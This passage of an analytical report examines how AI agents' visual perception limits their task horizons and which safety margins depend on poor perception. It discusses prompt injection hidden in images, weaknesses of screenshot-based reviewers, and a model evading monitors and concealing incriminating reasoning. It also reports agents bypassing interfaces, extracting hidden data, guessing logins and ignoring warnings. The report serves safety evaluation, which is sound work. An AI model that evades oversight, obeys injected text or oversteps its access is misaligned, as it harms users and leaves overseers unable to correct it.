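Experiments give another estimate, because this model multiplies the horizon by the logarithm of the old success rate divided by the logarithm of the new one. When Lim and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a true list of visible objects, success rose from 62% to 74%, which implies a horizon 1.6 times as long. This matches the audit's estimate, but partly by luck, since the experiment used few tasks. The cursor raised Mythos Preview's success with a robot arm from 6% to 32%, which implies a horizon 2.5 times as long. The rise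 in OSWorld scores from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 implies an increase of only 1.3 times, even if better vision produced the entire gain.

### Where the formula misleads

Agents recover from many errors, so a missed click may waste a turn without ruining the run. But missed clicks also make runs longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If planning errors can occur at every operation, the agent has four times as many chances to make one, so better aim would also prevent some planning errors. The formula would then understate the benefit of better sight. The effect seems to have been small on *OSWorld-Pro*, where Opus 4.8's better pointing saved steps but did not help it complete many more tasks.

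The formula also treats failure as random, so an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete any given two-hour task on about half its attempts. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

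Failures on long desktop tasks also cluster. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit on tasks that averaged 27 checks each. If it had an independent 55% chance of passing each check, it would pass all 27 less than once in a million tasks, but it completed about one task in five. Agents therefore seem to lack particular abilities that some tasks require. Better sight would greatly improve results on tasks where sight is the missing ability and would not help on many others. A single average value of *f* does not show this difference.

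Fixing one fault can also expose another. An agent that no longer misses the Submit button reaches the confirmation page, where it may overlook a warning. The XLANG team allowed for this by labelling a difficulty "untested" when an agent never reached it or found a way around it. If the newly reached parts of a task are harder than the earlier parts, the horizon grows less than the formula predicts.

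Some tasks are impossible until the agent's vision reaches a certain threshold. An agent that receives an icon as a blur six pixels wide may fail to identify it however many times it tries. A large improvement in vision can therefore achieve nothing if it still falls short of the threshold, while a small one can make the task possible if the agent was already close.

### The case for a sudden jump

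The benefit of better perception depends on how much developers have already reduced other errors. Suppose perception, planning and checking each cause a third of an agent's ruinous errors. Perfecting perception would make the horizon 1.5 times as long. But if developers first cut planning and checking errors by 90%, perception would cause 83% of the remaining errors, and perfecting it would make the horizon six times as long. The small values of *f* in past audits may therefore be a poor guide to future agents.

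Agents are improving quickly at tasks that need little sight. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. A model that can carry out a 12-hour software project already has much of the planning ability that a one-hour desktop task requires. If it lacks only adequate sight, it won't need to learn other skills for the desktop task once its perception improves.

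Steady gains in accuracy per step can also look like a sudden jump in task success when a task requires every step to be right. An agent that performs 50 steps with no chance to recover from errors succeeds 0.5% of the time at 90% accuracy per step, 8% at 95% and 61% at 99%.

Some short desktop tasks stay hard for agents because they require quick reactions or a visual check. The XLANG team concludes that software trends transfer only partly to computer use, which needs advances unrelated to task length. If agents fail a whole class of short tasks because they lack a single visual ability, an agent that acquires it could start completing them all at about the same time.

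GPT-6 Astra's better spatial reasoning may explain why it did far better on RoboDojo's robot tasks than GPT-5.5 did with the same controls.

### The case for gradual gains

Tasks differ in how well a model must see to do them. A model may be able to read a large button years before it can locate a tiny icon or judge whether a metal bracket matches its drawing. Some tasks become possible suddenly when perception passes a threshold, but average performance can still rise smoothly because the threshold varies from task to task. METR found roughly exponential or slightly faster growth in every domain it compared.

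Perception has also improved step by step. Opus 4.7 located controls better than Opus 4.6 even in images of the old size, and higher resolution helped further, but neither improvement caused a jump in performance on whole desktop tasks. Future models will probably keep improving slightly at reading, locating and state tracking with each release, because no single change would perfect all three.

Text-based agents also suggest that gains would be gradual. WebArena agents lagged even though they didn't have to interpret images, and the command-line agents in the matched comparisons had at most a modest lead over screen agents. An agent that suddenly gained perfect sight would still have those agents' weaknesses. Some weaknesses also lie outside any benchmark's interface. Epoch AI observed in 2025 that an AI can write a good email but may not know what its user discussed last week or which job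 offers would interest them.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models are also limited by weak judgment, which better sight is unlikely to fix. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in tests that depended on judgment, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

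The two arguments can both be right, because particular kinds of task may become possible suddenly, as simple picking and placing did for Astra, while the average horizon grows steadily. The best reason to expect a jump in the average is that perception may become the last major fault. If so, it should cause a growing share of failures as agents improve at everything else, but on desktops the measured share has fallen since 2024. Differences in counting may explain much of the fall, but the figures are not evidence that perception is becoming the last major fault there. Perception is more likely to become the last major fault in robots, because the models that control them still locate objects poorly and can't always use text instead.

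### How the 2025 forecasts fared

METR's comparison predicted that domains with horizons of seconds to minutes might follow an exponential path to days or weeks within five years. The prediction extrapolated past growth and did not depend on a breakthrough in vision. Applying the same formula to later results gives a rough check:

| Date | Best result | Typical human time | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---:|---:|
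| Spring 2025 | 42.5% on OSWorld | 2.6 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| June 2026 | 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified | 2.6 minutes | 17 minutes |
| June 2026 | 20.6% on *OSWorld 2.0* | 96 minutes | 20 minutes |
| September 2026 | 41.7% on *OSWorld 2.0* | 96 minutes | 65 minutes |

The September score is for Claude Fable 5.1, from AnotherWrapper's leaderboard *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026). The two June estimates for Opus 4.8 are surprisingly close, given that one comes from tasks of about two minutes and the other from tasks of about an hour and a half.

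If the June 2026 figure comes from *OSWorld 2.0*, the estimated horizon has grown about 11-fold since spring 2025, doubling every four months. Using the September result instead gives a doubling time of a little over three months. Both doubling times are within METR's range of two to six months for software and reasoning.

These figures depend on the assumptions that every task takes the median time, that METR's slope for software tasks applies here, and that passing every check in *OSWorld 2.0* is equivalent to passing an ordinary OSWorld task. They also depend on the human times being comparable, although the original times came from students who were new to the software and the later ones are estimates for skilled users. Anthropic may have run Fable 5.1 with different settings from those the XLANG team used for Opus 4.8.

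The borrowed slope is probably the weakest assumption. Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of *OSWorld 2.0*, and from that score the formula predicts about 38% success on a 30-minute task. But Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed only 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Based on the shorter tasks alone, Opus 4.7's horizon would be about eight minutes and the doubling time nearly six months.

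Even the slower estimate supports METR's view that computer use would keep growing exponentially, but it does not show that computer use has caught up with software. Naam reports a reconstruction that puts the frontier software horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is about 25 times the 65-minute estimate for computer use at 50% reliability, and the gap would be wider if both used 50%. Growth in the software horizon has also sped up, from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

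Measured in time, the lag may have shrunk slightly. Software models had a horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025, and computer-use agents passed that level roughly 18 months later, whereas METR originally estimated a two-year lag. This is weak evidence that computer-use agents are catching up, because the 65-minute figure is so uncertain.

Epoch AI was too optimistic about computer use. In 2025 it expected OSWorld scores above 85% by the end of the year, but Opus 4.8 was still slightly below that in June 2026. Extrapolating from the spring 2025 score with a four-month doubling time would have been much more accurate, giving 71% at the end of 2025 and 85% around June 2026. Cotra underestimated progress on software. In January 2026 her median forecast for the longest time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, and by March she considered that much too conservative.

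From 65 minutes, the computer-use horizon would reach a 40-hour working week by mid-2028 if it doubled every four months, or by autumn 2029 if it doubled every seven. Either would fulfil METR's forecast. But the next doublings may be harder than the last ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 software tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty climbs steadily after that. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If desktop tasks behave the same way, agents have just passed the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

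An agent with a week-long horizon at 50% reliability would still fail half of all week-long tasks. Under the constant-rate model, an agent with a 65-minute horizon at 50% reliability can handle tasks of only about one minute at 99%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

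## Safety arguments that depend on poor perception

Better perception would make agents more useful, but it would also undo some of the reasons for thinking they can't do harm. For example, a drone that mistakes walls for doorways can't follow a person through a building, even if its operator wants it to. This kind of protection, which lasts only while the system sees badly, is a perception-linked safety margin.

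The earlier measure of a bottleneck makes this definition more exact. Let *S* be a system's present success rate at a harmful task, *S*ₚ its success rate with perfect perception, and *D* the success rate at which the danger becomes unacceptable. The margin depends on perception when *S* is below *D* but *S*ₚ is at or above it. If *S*ₚ is also below *D*, something other than poor perception keeps the danger acceptable. For example, chat models are too slow to keep a legged robot balanced, however well they see.

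Other safeguards work however well the system sees. Chen and colleagues discuss several, including limiting an agent's permissions, referring decisions to a person, and providing ways to undo changes. An agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it, even with perfect sight. Better sight can strengthen some of these safeguards, because an agent has to notice a problem before it can ask for help.

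### Robots and drones

Berman and colleagues argue that testing a chat model alone understates what it could do in a robot, since a real deployment would probably include a trained controller. Simple aids, such as the robot arm's cursor and the robot dog's compass, also affect what the model can do. An evaluation used to rule out a danger should therefore give the model the best controller and aids an operator could plausibly supply.

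But a combined system can be capable even if the chat model contributes little. On familiar kitchen tasks, every chat model made the trained controller worse, so someone who already had that controller would have gained nothing by adding one. On new tasks that the controller couldn't do, the strongest chat model did add some capability. Evaluators who want to prevent accidents need to know what the whole system can do, while those deciding whether a model's release would help someone cause harm need to know what the model adds.

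A model that scores zero may still be able to succeed occasionally. Many models failed all 200 of their attempts to control the arm directly, but that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. A system with a 1.5% success rate would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Repeated failures with a real robot would be easy to notice, but this protection also does not work if nobody is watching.

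The drone tests in *Project Pilot* are the clearest example of a safety margin that depends on weak perception. Claude Fable 5 could not fly between rooms by itself because its 3D model of the office was poor, but this limit protects only against an AI that has to do the whole job. Staff at Andon Labs, who were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, had already completed the mission with software they wrote with AI help. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* similarly describes a consumer drone that follows its target through doorways using software written with public AI models.

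Poor perception had therefore already stopped providing a safety margin for a skilled team with AI help, at least indoors. Anthropic notes that the drones flew slowly in a single office with few people, and that nobody tested them outdoors in crowds.

Anthropic sees a pattern in its robot-dog experiments and in cybersecurity: models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work themselves. If that pattern continues, safety margins that depend on poor machine perception will disappear first for people who use AI as an assistant and later for AI systems acting alone, so a test of full autonomy would miss the earlier loss.

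### What developers' risk judgments rest on

The main risk judgments in recent system cards mostly concern abilities that need little vision. Anthropic's September 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Without assuming poor vision, Anthropic concludes that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and that the risk from automated AI research is low because the model is still much less capable than the company's human researchers.

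OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, the company's highest rating. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Most of that work involves code, so poor vision would offer little protection.

Anthropic's September card lists tests of charts, computer-aided design and desktop work, but none of robots. Anthropic publishes its robot research separately, so the omission doesn't mean that the company considers robots safe or ignores them. But if a new model were much better at controlling robots, the card released with it might not show the improvement.

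Developers are also working to improve the abilities whose weakness creates these margins. Google DeepMind (2026) says Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July, enhances spatial and physical reasoning. Anthropic advertises on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that the model can manipulate environments in robotics.

Poor perception can also limit the harm from computer use, though less obviously. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of 112 harmful computer tasks, such as unauthorised data collection, without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. The model refused 85.7% of them, the same share as its predecessor, Mythos 5. The harm from the remaining 14.3% depends on how well the model can operate the software, so the danger can grow even if the refusal rate stays the same. If the model completed a fifth of those tasks, about 3% of all the harmful requests would succeed, and if it completed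 two fifths, nearly 6% would.

Poor sight probably provides only a small part of this margin, because agents often have another way to act. The XLANG team examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in *OSWorld 2.0*. In about a third of them, the agent bypassed the interface that a user would see, and in about 14% it extracted hidden information from an application. The team found that agents tend to do these things when they meet obstacles, so an agent that can't find the right button may bypass the interface instead.

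### Harm that nobody intended

Poor perception can also cause harm, since one small checkbox can determine whether an action is harmless. Chen and colleagues point out that a chatbot's mistake often affects only its text, but the same mistake by an agent can delete a file or transfer money.

*Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) treats this as a security problem. An agent may approve an action because it has misread the screen, because someone has manipulated the screenshot, or because the screen changed after the agent looked. An attacker can exploit any of these to turn a routine click into one with special privileges, and the result can look like an ordinary mistake. More accurate clicking would reduce the accidents and might make attacks easier to recognise, but it would not prevent errors caused by the screen changing before the click.

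Weak perception that makes a robot hard to misuse can also make it dangerous to people nearby. The robot dog that charged at a reflection in a glass door nearly caused physical damage. In another run by Berman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had depth colours on its camera view, but at a corridor turn it still headed for some plants and a water cooler instead of the open space. The researchers could stop the robot dog, but a heavier or faster machine might do serious damage before anyone reacted.

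Better perception would not prevent every harmful action, though. The XLANG team added checks for harmful side effects to some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. One agent noticed that its computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. Another repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored warnings about recovering documents. A third uploaded a software project without noticing that one of its files contained a secret key. More careful reading might have prevented the leak, but the first agent filled the disk after reading the free space correctly.

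These are examples, so they don't show how often poor perception causes harm. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence about the other cause. It tested nine models on 90 tasks in which a careful agent should question the goal, such as when it is unsafe, ambiguous or impossible. On average, agents pursued the goal anyway 80.8% of the time. Prompts that encouraged caution helped, but substantial risk remained. The rate would be lower in ordinary work, since the tasks were chosen to expose the problem, and the models included older ones such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Better perception might only help an agent with this habit carry out a bad instruction more accurately.

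Training can also teach agents bad habits. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use training environments had accidentally rewarded guessing login details, and that the behaviour had spread to other environments. It removed the faulty environments from later training runs.

Newer models may be improving in both perception and judgment. OpenAI reports that Astra is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions on a computer, such as making unauthorised purchases or losing data. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better perception and how much from better judgment.

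### Hostile text in images

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will process, such as an email or a web page. An older model that works from pixels can't obey text that is too small or blurred for it to read, and a robot can't follow a sign it can't read. Better perception removes this accidental protection, but it may also help a model recognise that an instruction comes from an advertisement and not from its user.

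Published tests show that recent models resist these attacks better than earlier ones:

| Test | Attack success, earlier model | Attack success, newer model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, computer use | 2.50% (Fable 5) | 0.07% (Fable 5.1) |
| Anthropic, web browsing | 6.04% (Fable 5) | 2.64% (Fable 5.1) |
| Outside benchmark used by Anthropic, up to 15 attempts | 6.5% (Fable 5) | 1.0% (Fable 5.1) |
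| OpenAI, hostile content from third parties | 3.77% | 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Anthropic's figures come from tests without its special defences against injection. In Anthropic's tests, an older model also answered some of the requests, and it accounted for most of the successful browsing attacks. With Anthropic's strongest defences turned on, none of the browsing attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. The two companies' rates are not comparable because they use different attacks.

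On the outside benchmark, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it used a screen. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 4.1% of those cases, compared with 0.3% for coding. But in Anthropic's hardest coding test, 57% of attempts succeeded, and every success was on a request that the older model answered. Whether screen use or coding is more vulnerable depends on the attacker and on which model responds, so these results don't show that images are inherently the weaker channel.

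In Anthropic's computer-use test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.57% of the time without extended thinking and 0.18% with it. The model's vision was the same in both cases, so the twentyfold drop must have come from its reasoning about what it saw. This supports the view that judgment can outweigh any extra risk from reading more. In the hardest coding test, however, Opus 5 was slightly more vulnerable with thinking.

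Developers also train models to resist injection. OpenAI credits much of Astra's improvement to training against an automated attacker, so lower attack success rates in newer models don't show that better perception made them safer. Low rates still matter because one message can reach many agents. At a 0.07% success rate, an email that 10,000 agents read would mislead about seven of them, although real attackers usually can't tune their attacks to the target as closely as these testers did.

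### Reviewers that judge from screenshots

Developers increasingly use vision-language models to review agents' work, because people can't check millions of runs. But these safeguards have perceptual weaknesses too. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges of whether agents had completed their tasks. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time, but only 69.7% of the time on a harder set of 284 runs. About 70% of those runs were failures, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have done at least as well.

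In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task as complete. On the harder set, they were worst at catching perception failures and better at catching planning failures, which are often visible in the agent's written reasoning.

The judges relied heavily on the agent's text. Removing it lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while showing the judges a different selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. If an agent misreads the screen and confidently reports success, a judge that relies on the report will repeat the error.

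This dependence may become a bigger problem as models get better at controlling what they write. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. Screenshots give reviewers evidence other than the agent's own writing, so better vision could make reviewers a stronger safeguard. But reviewers would have to use the images, and the judges in this study gained almost nothing from seeing more of them.

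By default, the judges saw only the last five screenshots from runs of up to 100 steps, so a harmful click early in a run would appear only in the text. Sun and colleagues also measured whether judges recognised finished tasks, not whether they noticed harm, and an agent can leak a secret key while completing its task.

Using several reviewers helps less than one might expect, because they tend to fail on the same runs. A majority vote of three top reviewers was only about one point more accurate than the best reviewer alone. An agent and its reviewer may also miss the same things, especially if they use the same model.

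Separate checks that use different evidence could reduce this problem. *Visual Confused Deputy* proposes two, one on the target of a click and one on the agent's reasons for clicking. Either can block the action, and the two together worked better than either alone. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a model trained to catch visual mistakes, such as trying to use a button that was on an earlier screen but is no longer there.

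### Noticing a change early

Better perception would affect these protections differently, so a single perception score would give poor warning that they were weakening. The table lists what evaluators could measure for each.

| Protection or hazard | Likely effect of better sight | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and drones can't locate things well enough to do harm | Protection shrinks | Success on each part of the task, with the best available controller and aids |
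| Agents can't complete harmful computer tasks | Protection shrinks, probably slightly | Completion of the harmful tasks they don't refuse, with and without code |
| Misread screens and scenes cause accidents | Hazard shrinks | Harmful side effects, with normal sight and with the true state supplied |
| Agents ignore dangers they have noticed | Little change | Actions taken after an agent has correctly reported a warning |
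| Hostile text misleads agents | Unknown | Responses to the same text at different levels of legibility |
| Reviewers miss agents' errors of sight | Hazard shrinks if they use the images | Errors caught without the agent's own account |

Testing each part of a task separately can give early warning of a gain that would otherwise seem sudden. On the drone tasks, Anthropic found that models' best runs were about six months ahead of their average runs. A single success may therefore mean that reliable performance is not far off, but an evaluation that reports only averages would not reveal that success.

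Evaluators can also adapt the perfect-perception test to measure *S*ₚ before a model's perception improves. In the drone tests, they could give Fable 5 an accurate map of the office and let it attempt the rest of the mission alone. If it still failed, other weaknesses would provide some protection even after its perception improved. If it usually succeeded, only its inability to build the map would be preventing it from completing the mission, and the next model might be able to build one.

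Developers would then have time to limit agents' access and decide when a person must approve an action. Anthropic expects pressure to treat human oversight as a burden once models become reliable, which is a reason to make those decisions while poor perception still limits what agents can do.
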